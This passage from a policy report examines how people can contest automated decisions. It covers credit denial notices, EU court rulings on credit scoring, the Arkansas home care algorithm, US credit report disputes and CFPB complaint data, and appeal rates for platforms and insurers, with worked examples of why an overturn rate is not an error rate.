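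Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose when it used information from outside the application and its own files. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender has to name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. The applicant then knows whose file to check and dispute. If the stranger's payment came from the lender's own records, this rule doesn't tell her where to look.

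In a circular on how these duties apply to AI, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist when none of them fits. It also ruled out vague reasons and required lenders to disclose factors that might surprise people, such as data not normally found in a credit file, according to the extract published by Compliance Alliance. The agency withdrew this circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The commentary still requires lenders to give the actual reasons, even when an applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness.

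A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026, when the CFPB removed from Regulation B all references to disparate impact, the principle that a neutral rule can be discriminatory because of its effects. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists no change to adverse action notices among the main amendments. An applicant might now learn from her notice that a factor counted against her, show that it works against people like her, and find that the regulation no longer supports her claim. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the statute. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing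 and development association challenged the changes in federal court on 29 October.

Colorado has gone further than federal law. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 the state's banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. Under that rule, the applicant would see what she needs to know, which is the figure 2 next to "missed payments".

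### What Europeans can demand from a scoring agency

In Europe, the company that calculates a credit score is often not the company that refuses the applicant. This left a gap in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people a right to contest the ones it allows. The EU Court of Justice addressed this gap in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023.

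A lender refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a general outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The lender could hardly explain the score either, because SCHUFA had calculated it.

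The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. An applicant can then take her objections to the agency. If the law permits the automated decision, she can generally give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. The ruling may not cover a lender that really weighs the score against other evidence, and an applicant will find it hard to tell whether hers does. Stewart notes that the Court did not address whether people may test the scoring system.

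In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing too low. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed her meaningful information about the logic involved. The enforcement authority declined to enforce that ruling, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

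The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, because she could not use it. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. That is a counterfactual explanation, and the agency would still choose which counterfactual to give. For the loan applicant, "with an income of $55,000 you would have passed" might therefore be enough.

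The Court also rejected any blanket exception for trade secrets. An agency that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's interest in access against the agency's interest in secrecy and decides how much the person may see. This partly answers the secrecy objection to testing, since somebody independent can examine the model without publishing it.

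After the two judgments, a refused applicant can ask the agency for a copy of her data under Article 15 of the GDPR and an account of how it used them. The copy is probably more useful for finding a stranger's debt in her file. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR could also support a right to test the model and to learn how much equally good models disagree, but neither judgment went that far. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for certain high-risk systems.

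### What the Arkansas lawsuits uncovered

A person receiving home care in Arkansas would have had less use for a copy of her data. Until 2016, nurses there used their judgement to decide how many hours of help disabled and elderly people needed under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. The state then switched to an algorithm. An assessor filled in a long questionnaire, and the software used about 60 of the answers to place each person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help getting out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

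Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people whose hours had fallen. The litigation revealed that a software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and usually gave them too few hours. Because both faults were in software used for many recipients, a recipient could have checked every answer on her questionnaire and found them all correct without learning that the software had misused them.

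The right to test a decision might have helped here. A woman with diabetes could have removed the diagnosis from her answers and seen that her hours stayed the same. But she would have had to think of trying this, and unless she knew what the algorithm was meant to do, she might reasonably have concluded that diabetes was not supposed to matter, rather than recognising a fault. The lawyers could question the people who had designed and run the algorithm, which no recipient could do from home.

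In May 2018 a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the algorithm because the state had adopted it without properly notifying the public. The ruling did not depend on the coding errors.

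## Correcting wrong data: credit report disputes

Once the loan applicant has found the stranger's debt in her file, she has to get it removed. Americans have had a procedure for this since Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970. It is the longest-running mass procedure for correcting the data behind automated decisions. Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold most of the files. They keep records on roughly 200 million people, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). About 30,000 banks, debt collectors and other suppliers voluntarily send them the information.

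### From a letter to a three-digit code

The applicant can dispute the debt online, by phone or by post, and send supporting documents. The bureau has five business days to pass the dispute to the supplier, along with all the relevant information she sent. The bureau has 30 days to finish investigating, or up to 45 if she sends more information in the meantime. It must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong, and delete anything it cannot verify. She should get the result within five business days after the investigation ends.

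The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit against Experian, describes how the company handles more than a million disputes a month. If someone has sent documents, an employee checks whether they are conclusive enough to change the file at once, but Experian settles only a minority of disputes this way. For the rest, it sends the supplier of the data a one-page electronic form with the person's details, the account as it currently appears, and a three-digit code for the reason. Experian may also add a short description and attach the person's documents. The supplier replies with a two-digit code to confirm, change or delete the entry. Experian and the supplier usually have no other contact about the dispute.

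Reducing a dispute to a code can leave out the consumer's reason for it. Suppose a man owed $5,000 and his lender agreed to accept $3,000 as settlement, but his file still shows $2,000 unpaid. Experian's website tells him to choose "Account paid in full". The software translates this into code 106, which means he disputes the account's status or history. Code 010, for settlements, would fit much better. Experian's employees use it for disputes by phone and post, but the CFPB alleges that the website never uses it. The supplier may then look up the account, find that he did not pay the full $5,000, and confirm the entry.

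If the bureau rejects the dispute, the applicant can add a statement giving her side, and the bureau must include it in later reports that contain the disputed entry. A loan officer might read the statement, but a lender whose software takes in only a credit score probably won't. She can also sue, which takes far more time and money than filling in a form.

Bureaus have had little time to spend on each case. TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million entries in 2021, according to the news organisation ProPublica. If each worked 2,000 hours and they handled every entry by hand, they had about 32 seconds per entry. Software presumably dealt with many entries, and TransUnion says it has hired more people since.

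### How many files are wrong

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to measure errors in credit reports by having people check their own. Its researchers invited a random sample by post, and 3.9% responded. Trained assistants helped the 1,001 participants check 2,968 reports for mistakes that could affect their scores. Participants used the ordinary procedure to dispute the mistakes they found. FICO, the company that produces a widely used credit score, then calculated how much the corrections changed their scores.

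| Result | Participants | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one entry | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had every dispute resolved | 97 | 9.7% |
| Had a score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better credit tier | 52 | 5.2% |

People in the last row might now get a cheaper car loan. The FTC treated an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report. This definition is practical but imperfect, because a bureau also removes a correct entry if the supplier fails to verify it, and keeps a wrong one if the supplier insists. If the bureaus had accepted every dispute, scores would have changed on 363 reports instead of 211, so the number of reports with an error that affected the score is probably between the two. Participants mostly disputed entries that hurt them, so the study provides little evidence about errors in people's favour.

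Defenders of the bureaus could get a lower error rate from the same data by counting reports instead of people. *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, a short summary on the Utah legislature's website, puts the share of reports without an error that could change the price of a loan at 97.8%. The other 2.2% is 65 of 2,968 reports. The share of people affected is 5.2%, because each person has three reports and an error in one may be enough to raise the price of a loan. PERC (2017), a research organisation that had conducted its own accuracy study for the credit industry, mistakenly gives 2.2% as the share of participants.

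For a 2015 follow-up, the FTC surveyed 121 participants who still had an unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right, while 84 still thought at least some of the information was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up, and in a bureau's records they would look the same as the people who had changed their minds.

Few people outside the study check their files with a trained assistant. The Utah summary cites a CFPB estimate that only 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers with active credit disputed anything. If 26% of them had something to dispute, as in the FTC's sample, at most 15% of those people did so. The figure is rough because people who suspected a mistake may have been more likely to join the study, and some people who didn't dispute an error may have done so in a later year.

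### What happened to complaints in 2025 and 2026

Someone unhappy with a bureau's answer can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the bureau and expects a final response within 60 days. The bureaus do not publish the results of disputes that people send them directly, so these complaints are the best public evidence of how bureaus treat people. The CFPB received about 352,000 complaints of all kinds in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 5.1 million of the 2025 complaints concerned the three bureaus.

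Companies closed 40% of the 2025 complaints about credit and consumer reporting with non-monetary relief, such as a correction to a report. They closed another 51% with only an explanation, and most of the rest with an administrative response, such as a statement that they suspected fraud. ProPublica found that trends in relief differed greatly among the three bureaus.

| Bureau | Share of complaints ending in relief | What the CFPB did |
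|---|---|---|
| Equifax | No similar decline | Obtained $15 million and a binding order to fix disputes, January 2025 |
| Experian | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 | Sued in January 2025; the case continues |
| TransUnion | Roughly halved by October 2025 | Approved a case about disputes in July 2024 but never brought it |

The CFPB prefers to count complaints closed with relief, which rose about 60% at the three bureaus, from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. Total complaints to the agency more than doubled over the same period. The CFPB also learned that companies had been using different definitions of relief, and it has issued a new manual to standardise them. Because the definitions differed, it is unwise to compare Equifax's relief rate with Experian's. The fall in Experian's own rate from nearly 20% to under 1% is harder to dismiss, although a change in its definition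 could have contributed. Experian did not answer ProPublica's specific questions about the decline.

The collapse followed several years of improvement. In 2022 the CFPB published a critical report on the bureaus, and under the Biden administration relief rates rose to about ten times their 2020 level. In February 2025 the agency's new acting director, Russell Vought, ordered a stop to nearly all its work. The agency dropped a lawsuit accusing TransUnion of deceptive practices, which TransUnion denied, and later ended an agreement meant to fix the company's handling of credit freezes. It continued its suit against Experian, which denies the allegations. A court refused to dismiss that case in October 2025, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in 2026, according to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*.

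Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told ProPublica that only a lawsuit or a regulator makes the bureaus put in any effort. The pattern at Equifax fits this, since it was the only one of the three under a new binding order about disputes. But the order did not specifically mention CFPB complaints, and Experian's rate collapsed while the CFPB was suing it. TransUnion attributes its decline partly to a new process that sends poorly documented third-party complaints to another internal channel.

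The CFPB's latest staffing proposal would also shrink the team that handles complaints by 40% from its size at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Jacobs's *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* (2026) reports that the agency has stopped publishing complaints in consumers' own words, which will make it harder for outsiders to see what is going wrong. The agency said it stopped because the complaints were one-sided and unrepresentative. Most complaints are, but a reader can still use a hundred similar ones to work out where to look. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) has asked California to supervise the bureaus instead.

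### Why a good case can fail

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. Her score fell by about 85 points. ProPublica reports that she disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus then replied that they had verified the debt as hers. In December 2025 she tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible. TransUnion sent back a postcard saying it believed the dispute had not come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January.

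The procedure relies on the supplier to find its own mistake. If the supplier checks the dispute against the same database that produced the error, it will confirm the error. Attached documents could reveal the mistake, but the CFPB alleges that Experian sometimes fails to forward them and accepts a supplier's answer even when it is "improbable or illogical on its face". In a case like Sheppard's, a bureau could ask the supplier for the signed loan agreement or phone the manager who wrote the letter, though either would cost more than reading a two-digit code.

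Corrected errors can also come back. To prevent this, the law requires the supplier to certify a deleted entry before the bureau restores it, and the bureau must then tell the consumer. In its 2015 follow-up, the FTC found only two people whose deleted entries had reappeared, about 1% of those with corrected reports. The CFPB now alleges that Experian often fails to recognise a deleted entry when a new supplier reports it. If a lender sells the stranger's debt to a collection agency, for example, the debt could return to the applicant's file under the agency's name, and she would have to dispute it again.

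Even a lasting correction does not give her the loan. At her request, the bureau must tell lenders who recently received her report that it has deleted the debt, but the Act does not require them to reconsider. She has to apply again, perhaps after interest rates have risen or somebody else has bought the house. The correction also does not refund what the error has already cost her. If it made her pay 9% interest instead of 6% on a five-year, $20,000 car loan, she will pay about $1,710 extra over the life of the loan. A better procedure would be to send the corrected report back to the lender and have it rerun the application, which should take an automated lender seconds.

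### Mass-produced disputes

The bureaus reply that many complaints are illegitimate. Credit repair firms charge people to challenge negative entries, and Experian says some mislead customers into thinking the firms can remove accurate ones. A bureau must delete any entry it cannot verify in time, so a firm that disputes a thousand accurate late payments may get some of them deleted just because a data supplier was slow to answer. The CFPB also blames social media influencers and AI tools for the growth in complaints.

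The bureaus understandably filter out some illegitimate complaints, but their filters also reject legitimate ones. The CFPB and a House subcommittee both found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and dismissed legitimate concerns. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) describes software that rejects batches of complaints with common phrases, which can include complaints from consumers who asked ChatGPT to write theirs. Even if nine in ten of the 5.1 million complaints about the bureaus were illegitimate, a filter that wrongly rejected one in twenty of the rest would turn away 25,500 legitimate complaints.

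Since February 2026 the CFPB has warned people not to complain about a credit report unless they have already disputed the error with the bureau. The bureaus' trade association, which had asked for changes to the complaint system a week earlier, says the notices are needed to stop misuse. Giving the bureau the first chance to fix a mistake is reasonable, but someone has to establish whether it has had that chance. About 90% of complainants say they have already disputed the problem. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), Equifax confirmed a prior dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's rate was as high as the rate consumers reported.

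Consumer dishonesty does not easily explain that gap, because people often send the same complaint to all three bureaus. More likely, the bureaus search their records differently or count different things as a dispute. The CFPB is nevertheless considering a new option that would let bureaus return complaints from people who have not disputed with them first. If that option relies on the bureaus' own records, a bureau that lost someone's dispute could return her complaint because it has no record of the dispute.

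Checking identity seems a better filter than looking for familiar phrases. The CFPB now makes people with online accounts verify an email address and a phone number. If the credit bureau knows that a complaint comes from Sheppard, it doesn't matter much whether she copied the wording from a website, because the bureau still has to find out whose loan it is.

### What correct data cannot fix

Even if the bureau permanently deletes the stranger's debt and the lender reconsiders, the rule that put the debt in the applicant's file may still be there. Bureaus match records to people by details such as name, address, birth date and Social Security number. According to the FTC, they will accept a record with a different Social Security number if the other details match closely enough, since suppliers often leave the number out or get it wrong. The stranger's next debt could therefore end up in the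 applicant's file too, and other people's debts could end up in other files the same way.

Disputes also work poorly when information is missing. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that ten years of mortgage payments had disappeared from his file and that the bureaus refused to restore them. Lenders then told him his credit history was too short. Because suppliers report voluntarily, other payments may never be recorded at all, such as a tenant's ten years of on-time rent.

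Sometimes all the data are right but the decision is still wrong, as could happen in Arkansas when faulty software cut a person's home care. Checking a credit report would not reveal a similar fault in a lender's formula. A formula can also work as intended but apply an unfair rule, such as treating a payment missed during a week in hospital like any other missed payment. The bureau would correctly confirm that the applicant had missed the payment. After the *SCHUFA* judgment, a European applicant may be able to contest the score itself, but the American dispute procedure covers only whether the information is accurate and complete.

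## How many people appeal, and how to raise the number

When a person's data are right but the decision about her is wrong, correcting her file won't help. She has to appeal, but few people do.

| Adverse decision | Period | Number | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes a post (EU) | Jan–June 2025 | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% |
| Facebook closes an account (EU) | Jan–June 2025 | 108.7 million | 3.5% | 23% |
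| Facebook removes a Marketplace listing (EU) | Jan–June 2025 | 10.1 million | 1.4% | 8% |
| Michigan finds unemployment fraud | Oct 2013–Aug 2015 | 67,739 | 7.3% | no figure |
| Medicare Advantage insurer refuses to approve care | 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 81% |
| HealthCare.gov insurer refuses to pay a claim | 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% |

The Facebook rates are calculated from the counts in Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). They are approximate because some complaints concern removals from before January. Software made 81% of the post removals and 97% of the account closures. The Michigan row covers fraud cases from the MiDAS years, and its appeal rate is the share of those cases that the agency resolved on appeal.

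The insurance figures come from KFF, an American health policy research organisation. They are only a comparison, because they do not separate decisions by software from those by doctors or clerks. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of public health insurance for older and disabled Americans, and its insurers often require approval before treatment. In 2024 they refused 7.7% of 52.8 million requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The last row, from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), counts bills that insurers refused to pay after treatment, in plans people buy through a federal website.

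The appeal rates in those two rows differ by a factor of almost forty. A patient who is still waiting for an operation has more reason to appeal than one who has already had it, and her doctor can appeal for her. The 85 million denied claims also include many that nobody needed to appeal. If a clinic submits a new claim instead of resubmitting the old one, and the insurer pays it, the old one still counts as denied.

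### Counting appeals against platforms

The Digital Services Act gives users the right to appeal for free to the platform that restricted them. In the Act's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions this way, and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms, so the company that hears an appeal usually also wrote the rule.

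Calculating an appeal rate also requires the total number of decisions. Platforms have to file a copy of each statement of reasons in the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*, which in August 2026 showed 3.71 billion statements from 365 platforms over 180 days. Software alone made 42% of those decisions. At that pace, platforms would make about 15 billion decisions in two years, and 165 million appeals would be 1.1% of them.

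That percentage means very little, however. Maynard found in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping alone files the large majority of all statements, nearly all of them about product listings it removed. Maynard also puts the flow at around two billion statements a month, more than three times what the Commission's counter implies. A rate for one platform is more useful, but even that can depend on which official source is used for the denominator. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the database with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Snapchat reported 19.8 million actions taken on its own initiative to enforce its terms, while the database held only 690,000. Snapchat received about 131,000 complaints in that period, which is 0.7% of the actions in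 its own report but 19% of those in the database. For Facebook, the two sources differ by only about 7%.

Overturn rates have a similar problem. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the very large platforms' reports for the same half-year and found that they had wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of 45.3 million complaints. The total leaves out Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose how they ended. Including them would put the rate between 28% and 56%, depending on their outcomes. Rates also vary widely among platforms, from 9.6% at YouTube to 46% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN.

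### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

People choose whether to appeal, and those with a good case are more likely to do it. The reversal rates on appeal, 93.5% for SHEIN and 81% for Medicare Advantage insurers, therefore don't show what share of all SHEIN's decisions or all the insurers' refusals were wrong.

Suppose a deployer makes 1,000,000 adverse decisions, of which 50,000 are wrong. Suppose also that 20% of the wrongly treated people and 1% of the others appeal, and that the reviewers never make a mistake.

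| | Wrongly treated | Correctly treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 10,000 | 9,500 | 19,500 |
| Decisions overturned | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| People left with a wrong decision | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

The overturn rate is 51%, ten times the error rate of 5%, and 40,000 wrongly treated people get nothing. In general, if e is the error rate, a the appeal rate among the wrongly treated and b the appeal rate among everyone else, then with perfect review:

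overturn rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

If a and b both double because the deployer makes appeals easier for everybody, twice as many people get a remedy but the overturn rate stays at 51%. If only b rises, to 5%, the overturn rate drops to 17%, even though the deployer makes and corrects the same number of mistakes as before. So a falling overturn rate can mean better decisions, or more appeals from people with no case.

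Facebook's figures show that comparing overturn rates can be misleading when appeal rates differ. Facebook restored 4.0% of all the posts it removed for bullying and harassment, and 2.5% of those it removed under its cybersecurity rules. Yet the cybersecurity filter looks far worse by overturn rate. Users appealed only 2.6% of the cybersecurity removals, and Facebook restored a number equal to 94% of those appeals. For bullying and harassment, users appealed 23% of removals, and Facebook restored 17% of the posts they appealed.

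Meta prefers this second kind of measure. It publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of all content its software acted on that Meta later restored. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta warns that some restored posts were not errors and that some errors are never corrected. For Facebook posts, the rate ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The Maltese rate may be higher because the software is less accurate in Maltese or because Maltese speakers appeal more often, but the rate alone doesn't show which.

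An overturned decision may also have been reasonable when the deployer made it. KFF notes that an insurer may refuse a request because the doctor left out a document, then approve it once the document arrives. The patient still waited for her treatment, but the remedy is a better request form rather than training reviewers to be more generous.

Appeals do establish a minimum error rate. In the example, they show that at least 1% of the million decisions were wrong and at least 0.95% were right, so the error rate could be anywhere from 1% to about 99%. If every reversal in Medicare Advantage corrected an error, and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, between 9% and 98% of the refusals were wrong.

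To narrow such a range, a deployer has to review decisions that nobody appealed. In a random sample of 1,000, reviewers would find about 41 errors, and the deployer could estimate with 95% confidence that between 28,000 and 52,000 wrongly treated people had not appealed. At an assumed $40 per review, the sample would cost $40,000. Michigan reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the MiDAS years. Even if everyone who appealed had been innocent, their cases would make up only 10% of the wrongful findings.

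### Why people let a wrong decision stand

Some people who do not appeal have no reason to. Spam made up nearly half of the posts Facebook removed, and its senders appealed only 3.6% of the time. Without spam, the appeal rate for posts rises from 9.5% to 14.5%. The closed accounts probably include many fake ones that someone opened in bulk and will replace instead of appealing.

In Michigan, by contrast, most of the people who didn't appeal had been wronged. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burdens that official procedures impose on people into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. Any of these can stop someone from appealing.

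A person first has to learn that she may appeal and how. In 2023, KFF asked insured Americans whether they had a legal right to take a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Only 40% thought so, and 51% were unsure. Among people with the type of plan sold on HealthCare.gov, the share who knew was 34%. More people probably know about the first step, an appeal to the insurer, because it is more familiar than outside review. In the EU, Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. In KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark*, 43% of the audit reports gave a negative opinion on compliance with this requirement, the worst result for any provision.

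Compliance costs are the time, documents and money that an appeal takes. Someone who appeals a refused $90 laboratory bill with a 34% chance of winning can expect to gain about $31. If the appeal takes three hours, many sensible people will pay the bill instead. Small errors therefore carry very little risk for a deployer, even when there are a million of them.

An appeal procedure can also be too short for people to make their case. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals make it hard for users to explain why they disagree or to send supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies any breach. Half of all appeals from people whose content or accounts Facebook and Instagram had restricted got a decision within 54 minutes. That speed helps someone whose post a filter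 has plainly misread, but is less useful to someone who needs to explain that she quoted a threat in order to report it.

The psychological costs include stress, shame and fear of reprisal. Fear of reprisal is hard to measure because people who feel it have reason not to admit it in a survey from the deployer. The fear can be rational. A home care recipient who appeals the loss of ten hours may worry that the reviewer will take away ten more, and a shopkeeper who sells through a platform will still depend on it after the appeal. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can also stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly file obviously unfounded ones, and a user may not know how many failed complaints that takes. Deployers could remove part of the fear by stating in the notice that an appeal never leaves the appellant worse off. This rule would occasionally prevent them from using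 an appeal to correct an error that had benefited the appellant, but they could still correct it through a separate review.

Lack of help probably explains much of the rest. In the table, the appeal rate is highest for decisions that a doctor's office can contest for the patient, using staff who know the insurer's forms and fill them in often. Within Medicare Advantage, people appealed 1.6% of refusals by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% of refusals by CVS. Both insurers are covered by the same federal programme, so the gap is unlikely to come from the formal right to appeal. It may come from differences in the doctors, the treatments or the insurers' procedures, but KFF's data cannot separate these.

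### Reminders, forms and lawyers

A reminder is the cheapest measure. The best trial evidence comes from a similar problem, court attendance. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court*, tested two changes for people with minor summonses in New York City. A redesigned form with the date and place at the top cut missed appearances by 13%, and text messages by 21%. The effect on appeals could well be smaller, because people who miss a court date risk arrest, while missing an appeal deadline only leaves the bad decision in place.

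Suppose the deployer with a million adverse decisions texts everyone a reminder at two cents each, and appeals rise by half among both the wrongly and the correctly treated. The messages cost $20,000, and reviewing 9,750 more appeals at $40 each costs $390,000. The total is $410,000, or $82 for each of the 5,000 additional people who get a remedy. Almost all of that is spent on reviewing appeals, so a deployer that calls reminders too expensive is objecting mainly to the cost of review.

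Prefilled forms make appealing less work. The deployer already has the case number, the reasons for the decision and the facts it relied on, so it can print them on the form and ask the person to mark what is wrong. The form should also let people explain the problem in their own words and attach documents. Otherwise it will repeat a problem with credit disputes, where a dispute over a settled debt could be recorded under the wrong three-digit code.

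Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, compared information with practical help in a trial of about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them. Over nine months, 6% of people who were not contacted enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got a letter telling them they probably qualified. When the letter came with an offer of help with the application, 18% enrolled, so the offer of help added more than the letter did. Applying for a benefit differs from appealing, but both involve a form, some evidence and a possible refusal.

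The trial also supports the old suspicion of Felstiner and colleagues that extra help reaches people who are already better off. Those who enrolled because of the letter or the help had higher incomes and better health than those who enrolled without either. A deployer that offers help with appeals should therefore check who uses it, and perhaps call the people with the most to lose instead of waiting to hear from them.

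Free legal representation has done less well in at least one careful test. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evidence in Legal Assistance*, randomly offered representation by Harvard law students to people with unemployment benefit appeals in Massachusetts. The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether they won, and it delayed the proceedings, which matters to people without a wage. Some people who did not get the offer found a representative elsewhere, which would have made any effect of representation harder to detect.

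This evidence comes from one clinic and one kind of hearing, and it concerns only the chance of winning. Everyone in the trial had already appealed, so it could not show whether a lawyer's encouragement gets more people to appeal. At the invented lender, getting people to appeal was the step with by far the most room for improvement. Legal aid money might therefore do more good if spent on a telephone line for people who have just received a letter than on representation at hearings. Full representation makes more sense where the argument is technical or where many cases depend on the same fault, as in the Arkansas home care litigation.

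### Longer deadlines and payment during the appeal

A longer deadline helps people who learn of a decision late, fall ill or need time to get a document. It doesn't help people who never learn of the decision, and without a reminder it gives everyone else longer to forget to appeal. The deployer has to wait longer to know that a decision is final, and until then it must keep the records and perhaps some money in reserve. Platforms manage with the six months that European law requires, so it is hard to see why a benefits agency with similar computer records would need to stop accepting appeals after 30 days. An agency has a better argument for a short deadline when a third party, such as an employer who will have to pay, is waiting for the result.

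Losing an income while an appeal is pending can force people to give up. In 1970, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must hold a hearing before it stops someone's payments, because the person may be unable to live without them while she waits. This protection is valuable but expensive. Suppose all 19,500 appellants in the example keep receiving $600 a month during a three-month appeal. The agency will pay $18 million to the 10,000 who were right, which it owed them anyway, and $17.1 million to the 9,500 who were wrong. It can try to recover the $17.1 million, but then every appellant has to weigh the risk of a new $1,800 debt, and people with the least money may be the most afraid of debt.

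Continued payment also gives people with no case a reason to appeal. Faster decisions are the best answer to both problems. If the agency decides within one month, the amount at risk drops from $17.1 million to $5.7 million, and people who appeal only to gain time get much less of it.

Waiting costs far less when the agency is collecting an old debt, because it pays out nothing new. It can suspend wage deductions during the appeal and resume them if the person loses. Michigan's second lawsuit was about an agency that collected without waiting for appeals to finish.

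Moderation needs a different version of the rule, because a platform cannot reasonably leave a suspected scam online during an appeal. But it could let a suspended shopkeeper fulfil existing orders and access her customer list while she appeals.

### Reviewing decisions without waiting for an appeal

All these measures still depend on the person doing something. A deployer can instead review every adverse decision above a certain size, whether or not anyone objects. If a review costs c, a share e of the unappealed decisions is wrong, and a wrong decision costs the person L, then a review is worth its price when:

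e × L > c, or L > c / e

In the example, e is about 4.1%, so with $40 reviews the threshold is about $980. If only 1% of the unappealed decisions were wrong, the threshold would be $4,000. The formula leaves out some benefits, such as finding a shared fault early, and it assumes that reviewers catch every error. Even so, the threshold depends on e, so a deployer should first sample its unappealed decisions to estimate it.

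In Michigan, 70% of the unappealed fraud findings were wrong. At that error rate, even a $500 review would have been worthwhile for any finding that cost the person more than about $700. Patti Jo Cahoo was billed more than $35,000.

American health insurance offers some evidence on a more limited form of automatic review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects a patient's appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. In the other two markets that KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) examined, nothing happens unless she asks. The insurers' overturn rates for 2025 were:

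| Type of insurance | Overturn rate | Does a rejected appeal go to outside review automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 47% | No |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 43% | No |

The inspector general of the federal health department has suggested that automatic review may encourage Medicare Advantage insurers to examine appeals more carefully, because somebody will check the ones they reject. This is plausible, and automatic review also gets many more people a second opinion. When patients have to request a review, they rarely do, and in HealthCare.gov plans in 2024 they took only about 4% of their rejected appeals to an outside reviewer.

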